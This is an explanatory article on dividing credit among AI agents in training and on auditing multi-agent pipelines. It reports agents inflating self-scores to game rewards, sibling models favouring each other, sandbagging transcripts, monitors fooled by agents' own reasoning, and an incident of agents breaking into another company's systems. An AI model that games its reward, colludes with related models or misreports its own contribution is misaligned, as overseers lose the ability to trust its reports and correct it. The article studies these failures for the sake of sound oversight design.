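The simplest scheme gives both agents the same reward. If the Solver ignores the Thinker's useless reasoning and still gets the answer right, the Thinker receives as much reward as if it had solved the problem, and training reinforces the useless reasoning. The Thinker also loses as much reward as the Solver when its reasoning is good but the Solver makes an arithmetic error.

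The Thinker often makes little difference. Li and colleagues removed it from trained teams and measured how often the Solver was right alone:

| Model | Both agents | Solver alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 76.0% |

With a shared reward, the Thinker in the last row would receive the reward for every correct answer, although the team would have scored only 1.6 points lower without the Thinker. In some other pairings, the Solver was more accurate alone than with its partner.

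### Paying for the leave-one-out contribution

The first of the two methods, CCPO, rewards the Thinker for its leave-one-out contribution. For each problem, the pair makes several joint attempts, and the Solver makes the same number of attempts without seeing any reasoning. With 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Thinker's contribution is

joint result − Solver's result alone,

which can be 1, 0 or −1. CCPO then rescales this number before training on it.

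Each solo answer is a fresh attempt, so luck affects the result. If the Solver is right half the time with or without help, a Thinker that contributes nothing still scores 1 in a quarter of the comparisons and −1 in another quarter. These errors cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

The same subtraction doesn't work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no final answer. CCPO instead rewards the Solver with a blend of the joint result and its solo result, and the joint result counts for more if the Thinker has been helpful in the past. The blend probably stays close to even. For example, if a Thinker raises accuracy by 4.6 points and changes the outcome in a fifth of attempts, the formula gives the joint result a weight of about 53%.

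CCPO doesn't use an agent's assessment of its own contribution, so an inflated claim can't affect the reward, but it requires extra attempts and verifier checks. *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment* (2026) proposes saving computation by rerunning only what follows a changed message, much as *The Trace Is the State* does.

Leave-one-out rewards also have trouble with redundant work. Two reviewers that each found the same bug would both earn nothing. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) makes the same point about attempts that use the same reasoning on one problem.

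### Blending the agents' scores with a verdict

The second method, SEPO, replaces the extra attempts with the agents' opinions. Each agent scores its own contribution and its partner's on a fixed scale. Let a₁ be the Thinker's score for itself, b₁ the Solver's score for the Thinker, and a₂ and b₂ the corresponding scores for the Solver's contribution. SEPO combines them as

s₁ = η × a₁ + (1 − η) × b₁

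s₂ = η × a₂ + (1 − η) × b₂,

where η is the weight on self-scores. It then turns them into shares of the total, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

w₁ = s₁ ÷ (s₁ + s₂), w₂ = s₂ ÷ (s₁ + s₂).

An agent's bonus in one attempt is its share in that attempt minus its average share over all attempts at the same problem. Subtracting the average is optional. The reward is

- 1 + 0.2 × bonus if the answer is right
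- −1 − 0.2 × bonus if the answer is wrong.

With four attempts per problem, the bonus stays between −0.75 and 0.75. A right answer therefore scores at least 0.85 and a wrong one at most −0.85, so a wrong answer always scores lower than a right one, whatever the agent claims.

Both methods did better than the shared reward in many of the tests, most consistently on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On other sets, the shared reward was sometimes better. When the two agents ran on different models, SEPO did best on MATH500 and AMC23, and CCPO did best on AIME25 and MinervaMath.

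Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once and advise caution about small differences. AIME25, for example, has 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points. All the tests used two agents and mathematics problems. Better final answers also don't show that the agents divided the credit correctly.

### What inflated scores do to the reward

Suppose self-scores and peer scores have equal weight, and an honest score for either agent is 6. If both agents give themselves 9 and each other 6, both combined scores are 7.5 and each agent still gets 50%. If only the Thinker inflates its score, its share is

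7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 6) = 55.6%.

The extra 5.6 points change the Thinker's reward by only 0.011, which looks harmless next to a verdict worth 1 or −1. But most of the experiments used GRPO, a training method that judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. It converts each reward to

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

The verdicts dominate this number when some attempts are right and others wrong, but they cancel out when all four are right, so only the bonuses differ. Suppose the Thinker gives itself 9 in one of four right attempts and 6 in the rest. After the division, the attempt with the inflated score gets a value of about 1.73, almost the same as if it were the only right one of the four. A team that solves 80% of problems will have all four attempts right on at least 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of them, so SEPO's limit on the bonus protects less against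 inflated scores than it seems to.

Constant inflation does much less damage. If the Thinker gives itself 9 instead of 6 in every attempt, its share is 55.6% every time, and subtracting the group average leaves a bonus of zero. The correction is only approximate when the honest scores vary. If an agent always gives itself 9, its self-scores don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones, so the differences between its bonuses come entirely from its scores for its partner and its partner's scores.

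The damage comes from inflation that varies between attempts. Models can overrate their faulty work more than their good work, and the amount can vary from one faulty attempt to the next. Suppose all four attempts fail, the agents are equally to blame each time, and the Thinker gives itself 9 in two attempts and 6 in the others. Its share averages 52.8%, so its bonus is 2.8 points in the two inflated attempts. After a failure, a larger share means more blame. Training would therefore steer the Thinker away from what it did in those two attempts only because it rated its own work higher there, and would steer the Solver towards what it did in them.

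SEPO's formula also needs the agents to score how responsible each was for the result, as Ross and Sicoly asked spouses to do, rather than how well each performed. Suppose the Thinker's reasoning deserves a 9 for quality and the Solver ruins it with work that deserves a 3. If both agents score quality honestly, the Thinker's share is 75%, and it gets most of the blame for the failure.

### A reason to claim success and disown failure

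Even with the right question, SEPO pays an agent to answer it differently after success and after failure. The table shows what the Thinker can do if the Solver honestly gives both agents 6:

| Thinker's score for itself | Thinker's score for the Solver | Thinker's share | When this raises its reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 6 | 50.0% | Honest scores |
| 9 | 6 | 55.6% | After a right answer |
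| 6 | 3 | 57.1% | After a right answer |
| 9 | 3 | 62.5% | After a right answer |
| 3 | 6 | 42.9% | After a wrong answer |
| 6 | 9 | 44.4% | After a wrong answer |
| 3 | 9 | 37.5% | After a wrong answer |

An agent that maximised this reward would show a strong self-serving asymmetry, even if it started with none.

Ignoring the self-scores by setting η to zero would make the problem worse. The Thinker could still lower the Solver's score from 6 to 3, which would raise the Thinker's share to 6 ÷ 9 = 66.7%. Because the agents compete for a fixed total, an agent can increase its share by criticising its partner as well as by praising itself.

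Whether training would teach agents to do this depends on two details that Li and colleagues do not specify. One is whether the agents know the verdict when they give their scores. If they don't, an agent can still gain by claiming more credit when it is confident the answer is right. It would then learn to report its confidence, which is useful but does not measure its contribution.

The other question is whether training updates the scores or only the reasoning and the answer. If it updates the scores, it directly reinforces those that lead to higher reward. Otherwise, it doesn't directly teach the agents how to score, although their scores may still drift because training changes the model that produces them.

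### Training on self-assigned scores

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a case in which training did update the scores. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. There were three versions of the training:

- The model gave no grade, and its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.
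- The model graded its answer from 0 to 1, but the reward ignored the grade and used the outside measure.
- The model graded its answer, and the grade was the reward.

In the third version, a model can get the maximum reward by writing "1" after any answer. On summaries, the average grade exceeded average accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 when the reward ignored the grade. On film reviews, where right and wrong are clearer, the excess was only about 0.20. When the reward ignored the grade, grades for reviews and arithmetic were inflated little or not at all.

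The 0.55 is hard to interpret because Africa and Ting measured a summary's accuracy by how many words it shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. So a grade of 0.75 for a summary that scored 0.20 may not be overconfident. The comparison between 0.92 and 0.55 is more reliable, because the models graded themselves in the same way in both versions and only the reward differed.

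Some of that difference came from worse summaries. When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to inflate its grades and still do the task.

This arrangement is much more extreme than SEPO, where the verdict comes from outside. Both models were also small, and inflating a grade is one of the easiest ways to exploit a reward.

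Training can also reward inflated claims when another model gives the score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge was biased towards answers containing self-praise. On both datasets, the reward from this judge kept rising during training while the unbiased score levelled off or fell. An outside judge that reads agents' reports could create the same incentive if it favours confident reports.

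Self-assigned rewards sometimes help. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-32B learned from its own grades on health questions. It scored 0.486 when GPT-4.1 graded the results, compared with 0.446 for a reinforcement learning baseline. The model graded its answers against lists of criteria, which probably left less room for inflation than a single overall grade.

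Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, tried to correct the bias during training. Their agents did tasks such as cooking a meal in a text-based game, where few actions earn points. At the end, the agent rated each of its actions as useful (1) or not (−1), and these ratings supplemented the game's rewards.

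One flaw in the ratings was that models approved 81% of the times they had checked what they were carrying. After training on such ratings, these checks made up 24% of the agent's actions.

The remedy was an additional reward for ratings that matched the result. Let p be the fraction of the available points that the agent won and q its average rating of its actions. The calibration reward is

2 × clip(1.2 − 2 × |p − q|) − 1,

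where "clip" replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. A gap of up to 0.1 earns the full reward of 1, a gap of 0.35 earns nothing, and a gap of 0.6 or more costs 1 point. The table shows average success rates on test tasks in three environments:

| Model | Environment's rewards only | Plus the agent's ratings | Plus ratings and calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3% | 27.4% | 30.5% |
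| Qwen2 7B | 22.2% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.7% | 21.5% | 23.3% |

Even the biased ratings were slightly better than no ratings, and calibration helped all three models. But calibration corrects only an agent's overall optimism, so an agent in a team could rate the joint result perfectly and still claim too much credit for it.

A model can also reward itself without scoring its answers. One method that *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) examines rewards each answer by the share of the model's answers that agree with it. If three of four attempts make the same mistake and the fourth is right, each wrong answer gets a reward of 0.75 and the right one gets 0.25. Sibling agents that share a blind spot could reinforce it in the same way by approving each other's work.

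### Shapley-based rewards

Shapley values can set rewards without asking agents for their opinions. Yang and colleagues propose training teams this way. They would replay a recorded run up to the first turn of an omitted agent, then regenerate the rest without that agent. They have not yet tested the proposal.

If a verifier scores the results, an agent can't raise its Shapley value by making claims. Nothing it writes affects what a group achieves without it, so it can gain only by improving the results of groups it belongs to.

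The main drawback is the number of runs required. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes exact values for small teams and sampling for larger ones. Sampling means choosing a random order, adding the agents one at a time, and recording how much each one contributes. For ten agents, 20 random orders take at most 181 runs, compared with about a thousand for an exact answer. The paper also proposes subtracting what each agent costs to run, so an expensive agent has to contribute more to earn the same credit.

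*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) saves computation by calculating Shapley-based credit for only a fraction of the calls to subagents and giving the other calls no credit. A higher fraction made training take more computation, but the trained system then produced less text to do its tasks. Developers who run a system many times might therefore save enough computation to make up for the extra training.

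A judge that reads the conversation log needs even less computation. Ebrahimi and colleagues hide such a judge's scores from the agents to keep them from gaming the scores. This is sensible in their system, where the scores only determine how much weight each agent's answers get, but it would protect less well if the scores were training rewards. Reinforcement learning changes a model according to its rewards whether or not the model sees them, so agents could still learn to raise their scores through what they write in the log.

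### Negotiated shares

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has agents estimate their own contributions and then bargain over the reward. The simplest test is a game in which one agent can give up 1 point to pull a lever, which lets the other win 10 points by going through a door. Together they gain 9 points, and neither can gain anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent at the door should therefore give its partner 5.5 of its 10 points.

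Agents that cared only about their own points consistently failed to cooperate without negotiation and sometimes succeeded with ordinary negotiation. They cooperated when prompted to consider how their actions would help or harm others, but the first agent to reach an agreement could end up with far more than its share. The full method, which also has agents calculate their contributions afterwards, brought the shares close to the Shapley values.

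As printed, the formula for that last step mistakenly uses what an agent adds to the full team every time, so it gives the leave-one-out contribution instead of the Shapley value. In the lever game, each agent would claim 9 points, so their claims would add up to 18 when there are only 9 to share. The agents would have to bargain away the excess even if both followed the formula honestly.

Hua and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated software company. They compared each role's share of the reward with a benchmark based on lines of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. The results for a simple health calculator were:

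| Role | Benchmark share | Share of the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | 7.5–17.5% | 15% |
| Counselor | 2.1–6.4% | 3% |
| Chief product officer | 5.4–14.4% | 20% |
| Chief technology officer | 5.0–11.7% | 25% |
| Programmer | 30.9–47.1% | 25% |
| Reviewer | 11.1–17.9% | 12% |

The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and received the same share as the technology officer, who made two decisions. Three of the six shares fell within the benchmark range, as did four of six on a second task. Hua and colleagues see this as good agreement and attribute the discrepancies among managers to subjective judgment. They also once describe the rewards as "human-assigned", so it is unclear how much the agents' bargaining determined them.

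Negotiation makes overclaiming visible, because two agents can't both take 70% of one reward. But each agent's claim about its own contribution still affects its share, so negotiation may favour whichever agent bargains harder.

### Dividing credit without asking agents about themselves

Economists have designed rules that prevent participants from influencing their own shares through their reports. *Impartial division of a dollar* (de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman, 2008) proposes rules under which each participant reports only how much the others deserve relative to one another. A coder might report that the planner deserves twice as much as the reviewer, but it doesn't report on its own share, and its report can't change that share indirectly. If all the reports fit a single division, the rules produce that division.

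With two agents, no such rule can make the shares depend on the reports. If the total is fixed and the Thinker's report can't affect the Thinker's share, it can't affect the Solver's either. The same holds for the Solver's report. SEPO has two agents, so its shares can't be impartial unless they ignore the scores.

With three agents, only one rule satisfies the conditions. The planner's share is

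1 ÷ (1 + x + y),

where x is the reviewer's share relative to the planner's, according to the coder, and y is the coder's share relative to the planner's, according to the reviewer. The other two shares work the same way. If everyone reports that the others deserve equal amounts, each agent gets a third.

Suppose the reviewer instead reports that the coder deserves twice as much as the planner, while the other two reports stay the same. The planner gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 25%, the coder gets 40%, and the reviewer still gets 33.3%. The shares add up to 98.3%, and nobody gets the remaining 1.7%. With three agents, some of the total is always lost unless the reports are consistent with each other.

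That is a serious drawback for business partners dividing a profit, but it matters less in training, where rewards don't have to add up to a fixed amount. For the same reason, a two-agent system could use peer scores impartially if it stopped converting them to shares. The Solver's score for the Thinker would then affect only the Thinker's reward, and vice versa, so neither agent could gain by giving the other a low score.

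De Clippel and colleagues show how to allocate the whole total among four or more agents. They divide it into as many equal parts as there are agents. For each part, a different agent gives no opinion and receives whatever is left after the rule sets the others' shares. *A New Approach to Impartial Division* (2019) presents another method that always allocates everything, but when the reports agree on a division, the result may only be close to it.

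Under an impartial rule, an agent's report doesn't affect its own share, so an agent that cares only about that share has no reason to lie but also no reason to report carefully. It could answer at random and lose nothing. Even under an impartial rule, a coding agent that never saw the planning agent's work can't judge it well.

The rules also don't stop siblings from favouring each other. Suppose four agents deserve 25% each, and the planner and coder are siblings. The planner and coder each report that the other deserves twice as much as either of the two unrelated agents, who report honestly. Under one of the exact rules in de Clippel and colleagues' paper, the siblings get 29.2% each and the others get 20.8% each. If only the planner favours its sibling, the coder still gets 29.2%, but the planner gets 25%. An agent's report never raises its own share, so each sibling gains only from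 the other's report. The siblings don't have to coordinate, since judges can favour related models simply because they rate the same kind of work highly.

A developer could tell siblings not to rate each other. The rules allow missing opinions as long as at least two other agents can compare each pair. In a team of four with one pair of siblings, only one agent could compare a sibling with an unrelated agent, so the team would need at least five members. If every agent ran on the same model, no agent could rate any other.

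## Auditing a pipeline whose agents report on themselves

When a pipeline fails, someone has to work out which agent caused it to fail. An auditor is a person or a model that had no part in the work and tries to establish who did what. An auditor's accuracy depends on what it can read.

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong prices. The planner specified dollars, the coder wrote the program for euros, and the reviewer noticed the mismatch but guessed that the plan was at fault. The auditor might have:

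- the agents' reports, including the reviewer's mistaken guess
- an execution trace, which records every message, tool call and result
- the plan and the code themselves, without anyone's comments.

Reports are quick to read. A trace contains more of the evidence but can be enormous, and if several companies run parts of the pipeline, they may have no shared trace.

Automated failure attribution is the use of a program to identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. In *Which agent causes task failures and when?*, Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025) released failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. According to Arslan, their best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than guessing.

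Mengzhuo Chen and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Seeing the whole elephant* that earlier benchmarks showed only the agents' outputs. In their own benchmark, full traces improved results by up to 76% over partial ones. Even that best-case improvement would raise an accuracy of 14.2% to only 25%.

Even an auditor with a full trace can be misled by what the agents wrote in it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so METR used AI agents to analyse them. METR warned that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

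### One planted fault and six reports

Arslan measured how much an auditor relies on the agents' conclusions, using the simulated supply chain described earlier. Its six agents certify raw materials, manufacture the goods, inspect them, ship them, and receive them at a distributor and then a shop. The planted fault is either a quantity that contradicts earlier figures or a missing document.

Each agent files a report. If it noticed a problem, the report gives the type of problem, the step where the agent suspects it began, and what the agent saw. Agents never read each other's reports, so one agent's mistaken theory can't spread to the next.

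The auditor, a Qwen3 model, then named the step where the fault had entered. Guessing among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time. The auditor's accuracy was:

| Model running the chain | Auditor reads the reports | Auditor reads the raw documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2% | 63.3% |

The GPT agents' reports were a poor guide because the agents blamed step 1 so often. In 95% of cases with either chain, the auditor chose a step that some agent had suggested.

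In 59.5% of the GPT cases, no agent had suggested the true origin. The auditor found it in 4.1% of these cases when it read the reports, but in 60.3% when it read the raw documents. With the reports, it did much worse than guessing because it kept choosing among the agents' suggestions, which were all wrong.

Arslan then removed the suspected origin from each report and changed nothing else:

| Model running the chain | Did any agent suggest the true origin? | Accuracy with suggestions | Accuracy without them | Change in points |
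| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

The auditor had less to read and did much better where the agents had been wrong. It still scored below the 60.3% it achieved with the raw documents, so the suggestions were not the reports' only problem.

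Some of the agents' descriptions also named the true origin, so the auditor could have simply read it there. This happened in only 4 of the 5,864 GPT cases in the first row, but in nearly a third of the corresponding Claude cases. Leaving out those Claude cases reduced the gain from 26.7 points to 20.1.

Arslan had not planned this test in advance. The planned test measured whether agents told that they shared responsibility would become worse at raising alarms as more companies took part, and it showed no such effect. But the result on deleted suggestions held up when Arslan reran both versions in random order, with gains of 41.3 and 29.0 points.

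Agents' suggestions can also lead an auditor to blame someone when nothing has gone wrong. In fault-free runs where an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed someone in 34.4% of GPT cases and 62.6% of Claude cases. It blamed nobody in the 7,996 fault-free runs where no agent had raised an alarm.

Arslan concludes that the auditor mostly relays accusations and almost never originates them. The false alarms support the claim that it relays them. The silent runs are weaker evidence that it rarely originates them, because accusing nobody was correct in those runs. A better test would use faulty runs in which no agent noticed the fault.

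### When to hide the agents' conclusions

Removing the suggestions helps when the agents are wrong and hurts when they are right, so the overall effect depends on how often each happens. Let *p* be the fraction of cases in which no agent suggests the true origin. The overall change in accuracy is

*p* × (change when no agent is right) + (1 − *p*) × (change when some agent is right).

For the Claude chains, *p* was 2,407 out of 8,846 cases, or 27.2%. The formula gives

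0.272 × 26.7 − 0.728 × 9.0 = 7.3 − 6.6 = 0.7 points.

Arslan reports an overall change of 0.3 points, so removing the suggestions made almost no difference to these chains.

Setting the formula to zero gives the error rate at which a developer would break even. For the Claude chains this is

9.0 ÷ (26.7 + 9.0) = 25%,

and for the GPT chains it is 14.7 ÷ (41.2 + 14.7) = 26%. With this auditor, it was therefore worth hiding the suggestions if all the agents were wrong in more than about a quarter of cases. The GPT agents were far above that level.

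The formula predicts a gain of 18.6 points for the GPT chains, but overall accuracy rose by only 9.5 points, from 26.0% to 35.5%. The overall figures probably cover a different set of cases. A developer can rely on the formula here for the direction of the effect, but not for its exact size.

To estimate *p* for a real pipeline, a developer can plant faults in test runs and count how often the agents trace them correctly. This works only if the planted faults resemble the ones that occur in practice, because agents that are good at tracing a missing document may be bad at tracing a misunderstood instruction.

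### Other auditors and another kind of chain

Arslan repeated the test with three other auditors, and then with a chain of software vendors whose six agents take in source code, build the program, test it, analyse it, scan it for security problems and release it. The table shows how many points the auditor gained from the deletion when no agent had suggested the true origin:

| Test | GPT-4.1 Mini chains | Claude Haiku 4.5 chains |
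| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as auditor | +38.3 | +25.9 |
| GPT-5 as auditor | +23.1 | +8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as auditor | +39.0 | +30.5 |
| Software vendors | +47.7 | +61.1 |

All eight gains were statistically reliable. The losses from hiding correct suggestions varied much more. On the GPT chains, GPT-5 lost 30.0 points and Sonnet 5 lost 17.5, both more than the original auditor did, but neither had a clear loss on the Claude chains. The software chains also showed no clear loss, probably because the rest of the record contained enough evidence to find the origin.

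More capable auditors were not necessarily more independent. Without the suggestions, GPT-5 found the true origin in 28.1% of the GPT cases where the agents had all been wrong, compared with 45.2% for the much smaller Qwen model. However, GPT-5 judged only a sample of about 200 cases. Sonnet 5 did best on the Claude chains, where it was right 46.0% of the time even when shown the misleading suggestions.

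### Rules for designing an audit

An agent's report should record its observations and conclusions in separate fields. The developer can then hide the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to the engineers who have to fix the problem quickly. Arslan recommends this over deleting the conclusions. Hiding them makes the audit less accurate when the agents are right and the rest of the record contains little evidence.

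The same rule applies to an agent's explanation of its own behaviour. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes an Anthropic incident report in which a monitor flagged about 1% of Claude's actions when it could read Claude's reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

An auditor could also read the observations and commit to an answer before seeing the agents' conclusions. This might keep some of the benefit of correct suggestions, but Arslan did not test it.

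**The auditor's instructions should not say that there is a fault.** When Arslan's instructions stated that someone had introduced a defect, the auditor agreed in 62.3% of faultless, silent GPT runs and 83.3% of such Claude runs. Telling the auditor that there might be no fault raised its accuracy on faulty GPT runs from 26.0% to 38.2% and made no difference on Claude runs.

**Reviewing work in a fresh context can make the review more accurate.** GPT-5 separated its good patches from its bad ones most accurately in a new conversation, though Song found the benefit less certain for ordinary reviews. The reviewer also has to spend time rereading the material, and loses the reasons for decisions that look strange, such as a workaround for a bug in someone else's software. If the coder supplies an explanation, it should consist of things the reviewer can check, such as "this test fails without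 the workaround" rather than "the workaround is safe".

Self-ratings are best left out of the verdict, because they tracked accuracy less well than the average of other models' ratings did. Arslan discarded a related measure, in which the same model named the origin of a fault and rated the evidence for it. A model that failed to find the origin might have reported no evidence, so its rating would be a poor measure of how much the record contained.

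A developer who ignores what agents say about themselves may miss a guessed figure or a skipped test that is recorded nowhere else. The auditor should see such admissions because they report what the agent did, whereas a self-rating of 9 out of 10 gives the auditor nothing to check.

**Judges should come from other model families.** Judges tend to favour answers from related models, so a model related to the coder is a poor choice to decide whether the coder or an unrelated reviewer was at fault. Using another family may mean sending confidential records to a competitor or using a weaker model. It also doesn't guarantee independence, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

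Model family was not the main cause of the deference in Arslan's experiment. When the suggestions were wrong, GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 both did better on the Claude chains than on the GPT chains. If each model had deferred more to its own family, Sonnet 5 would have done worse on the Claude chains. GPT-5's result fits that explanation, but the quality of the reports explains it just as well.

**An audit should compare agents at the same position in the chain.** Differences in position explained why Arslan's agents had seemed to shield their own companies. Position also affects how often an auditor finds a fault. In cases where the GPT agents had all been wrong, the auditor, working without their suggestions, located 21.9% of the faults planted at step 1 and 73.5% of those planted at step 5. If one supplier always ran step 1 and another always ran step 5, the first would escape blame far more often.

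To separate an agent's performance from the effect of its position in the pipeline, a developer has to rotate agents between steps or plant faults evenly across the steps. Rotation takes a lot of resources, and it is impossible if only one agent can do a job. In that case the developer can at least report the auditor's accuracy for each step, so that nobody thinks an agent made few errors when the auditor failed to detect them.

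A monitor is a model that watches agents for bad behaviour. If a monitor will watch work it has just produced, developers should test it on such work (an on-policy test), because a test on other models' work can miss its leniency towards its own. An on-policy test needs new examples for every model and a verifier to identify the bad ones, and the developer has to repeat it when the model changes.

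Hall and Thompson tested newer models on transcripts that METR had collected by October 2025. This is a reasonable test of whether those models can catch other agents, but it can't show how well GPT-6 Astra would catch itself. Many of the transcripts of sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) were also artificial, because researchers had told a model to sabotage a task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning.

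**An auditor's acceptable error rate depends on the purpose of the audit.** When Hall and Thompson allowed auditors to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all cheating on tasks and about 80% of sandbagging. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, such an auditor would flag about 80 of them along with 495 innocent ones, so only about 14% of its accusations would be correct.

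The same auditor can still estimate how common sandbagging is. It flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and correcting for its known error rates gives

(5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%,

which is the true figure. The correction is sensitive, though. If the real false-alarm rate were 5.5% and the developer still assumed 5%, the estimate would be about 1.7%. Hall and Thompson likewise conclude that these auditors are useful for measuring how common bad behaviour is, but not where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

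### People misattribute errors too

A human auditor avoids the biases that come from sharing a model with the agents, but can still blame the wrong agent. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who commanded one side in a simulated naval battle. Each player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players saw the final score only at the end.

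After a bad result, players often failed to identify which decisions had caused it. They tended to blame one of the advisers, then changed parts of their strategy that had little to do with the failure. They changed their strategy more after bad results than after good ones.

Parakh and Feigh infer much of this from how people played the next game. This evidence is indirect, because the difficulty changed from game to game and a player might have had other reasons to try something new. The sample was also small. But the players faced a problem that pipeline auditors also face, because each decision affected what happened next and the outcome came long after the decision that caused it.

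People can also defer to an agent's conclusions, as Arslan's auditor did. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Where several choices were reasonable, the researchers randomly assigned the agent one to favour, and the analysts chose it 86% of the time. If there had been two equally likely options, analysts who ignored the agent would have made the same choice about half the time.

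The analysts were making decisions rather than assigning blame, and an expert may reasonably accept a recommendation when both options are good. But an auditor who uses an AI assistant to read thousands of pages is in a similar position, so human auditors should also write down their verdict before they see the agent's.

### Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research

These rules bear on Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so they were judging how much of the joint work a member of their own model family had led.

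The figure is one of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The others are how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the post, explains that the estimate sorts work by level of automation. Claude collaborates with people at level 3, leads at level 4, and works with full autonomy at level 5. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work at level 3 or above, including 26% at level 4 and none at level 5.

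So at least 64% of the work was at level 3, just below the threshold for "leading", and the headline figure depends heavily on where the judge places that threshold. If people would put 20% of the work at level 4 and 70% at level 3, a judge that moved one in twelve of the level 3 tasks up a level would produce a figure of about 26%. A judge that was slightly too strict could instead make 26% an underestimate.

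The company held a workshop where external experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements, and it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. These evaluators would monitor figures such as this one. According to PyTorchKR, outside verification would require a common method and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. A workshop on measurement is useful, but it doesn't test whether the judge rated the August work correctly.

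The most direct test would be for people and another company's model to rate a random sample of the same records, using the same definitions. If Claude put more of the work at level 4 than they did, it might be favouring itself, or it might just have a lower standard for "leading". To tell these apart, the sample should include similar work that people did with a different company's model. Suppose the two judges put these shares of the work at level 4:

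| Judge | Work with Claude | Work with another company's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 26% | 20% |
| Outside judge, if Claude is lenient to everyone | 21% | 15% |
| Outside judge, if Claude favours itself | 21% | 20% |

In the second row, both judges find a gap of 6 points between the two kinds of work, so Claude is just a more lenient grader. In the third, Claude finds a gap of 6 points but the outside judge finds only 1, and the 5-point difference suggests favouritism by one of them. A third judge, from neither company, could help to show which.

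Even an impartial outside judge could give Claude too much credit if the records leave out some of the researchers' work. Logs of Claude's work would show every step it took, but not the lunch conversation in which two researchers chose the problem. To test for this, Anthropic could add the researchers' notes and meeting records for some tasks and see whether Claude's ratings fell. The ratings might instead rise if the notes showed that an idea credited to a researcher had come from Claude.

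The researchers' own opinions would be a useful check, though people overclaim too, so it would be better to ask them about their colleagues' tasks as well as their own. Anthropic could also set some tasks where staff decide in advance who will choose the question, plan the work and check the result. The judge's rating could then be compared with something close to a right answer.

The rise from under 1% to 26% needs a separate check, because a newer Claude model may apply a different standard for what counts as leading. The same judge should rate both the February and August records. Errors in the trend matter because forecasters already use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year.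 If some of the rise came from a change of judge, those dates would be too early.

None of this is evidence that the estimate is inflated, and some outside evidence suggests it isn't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis.

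Anthropic may have underestimated how far its models had come. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

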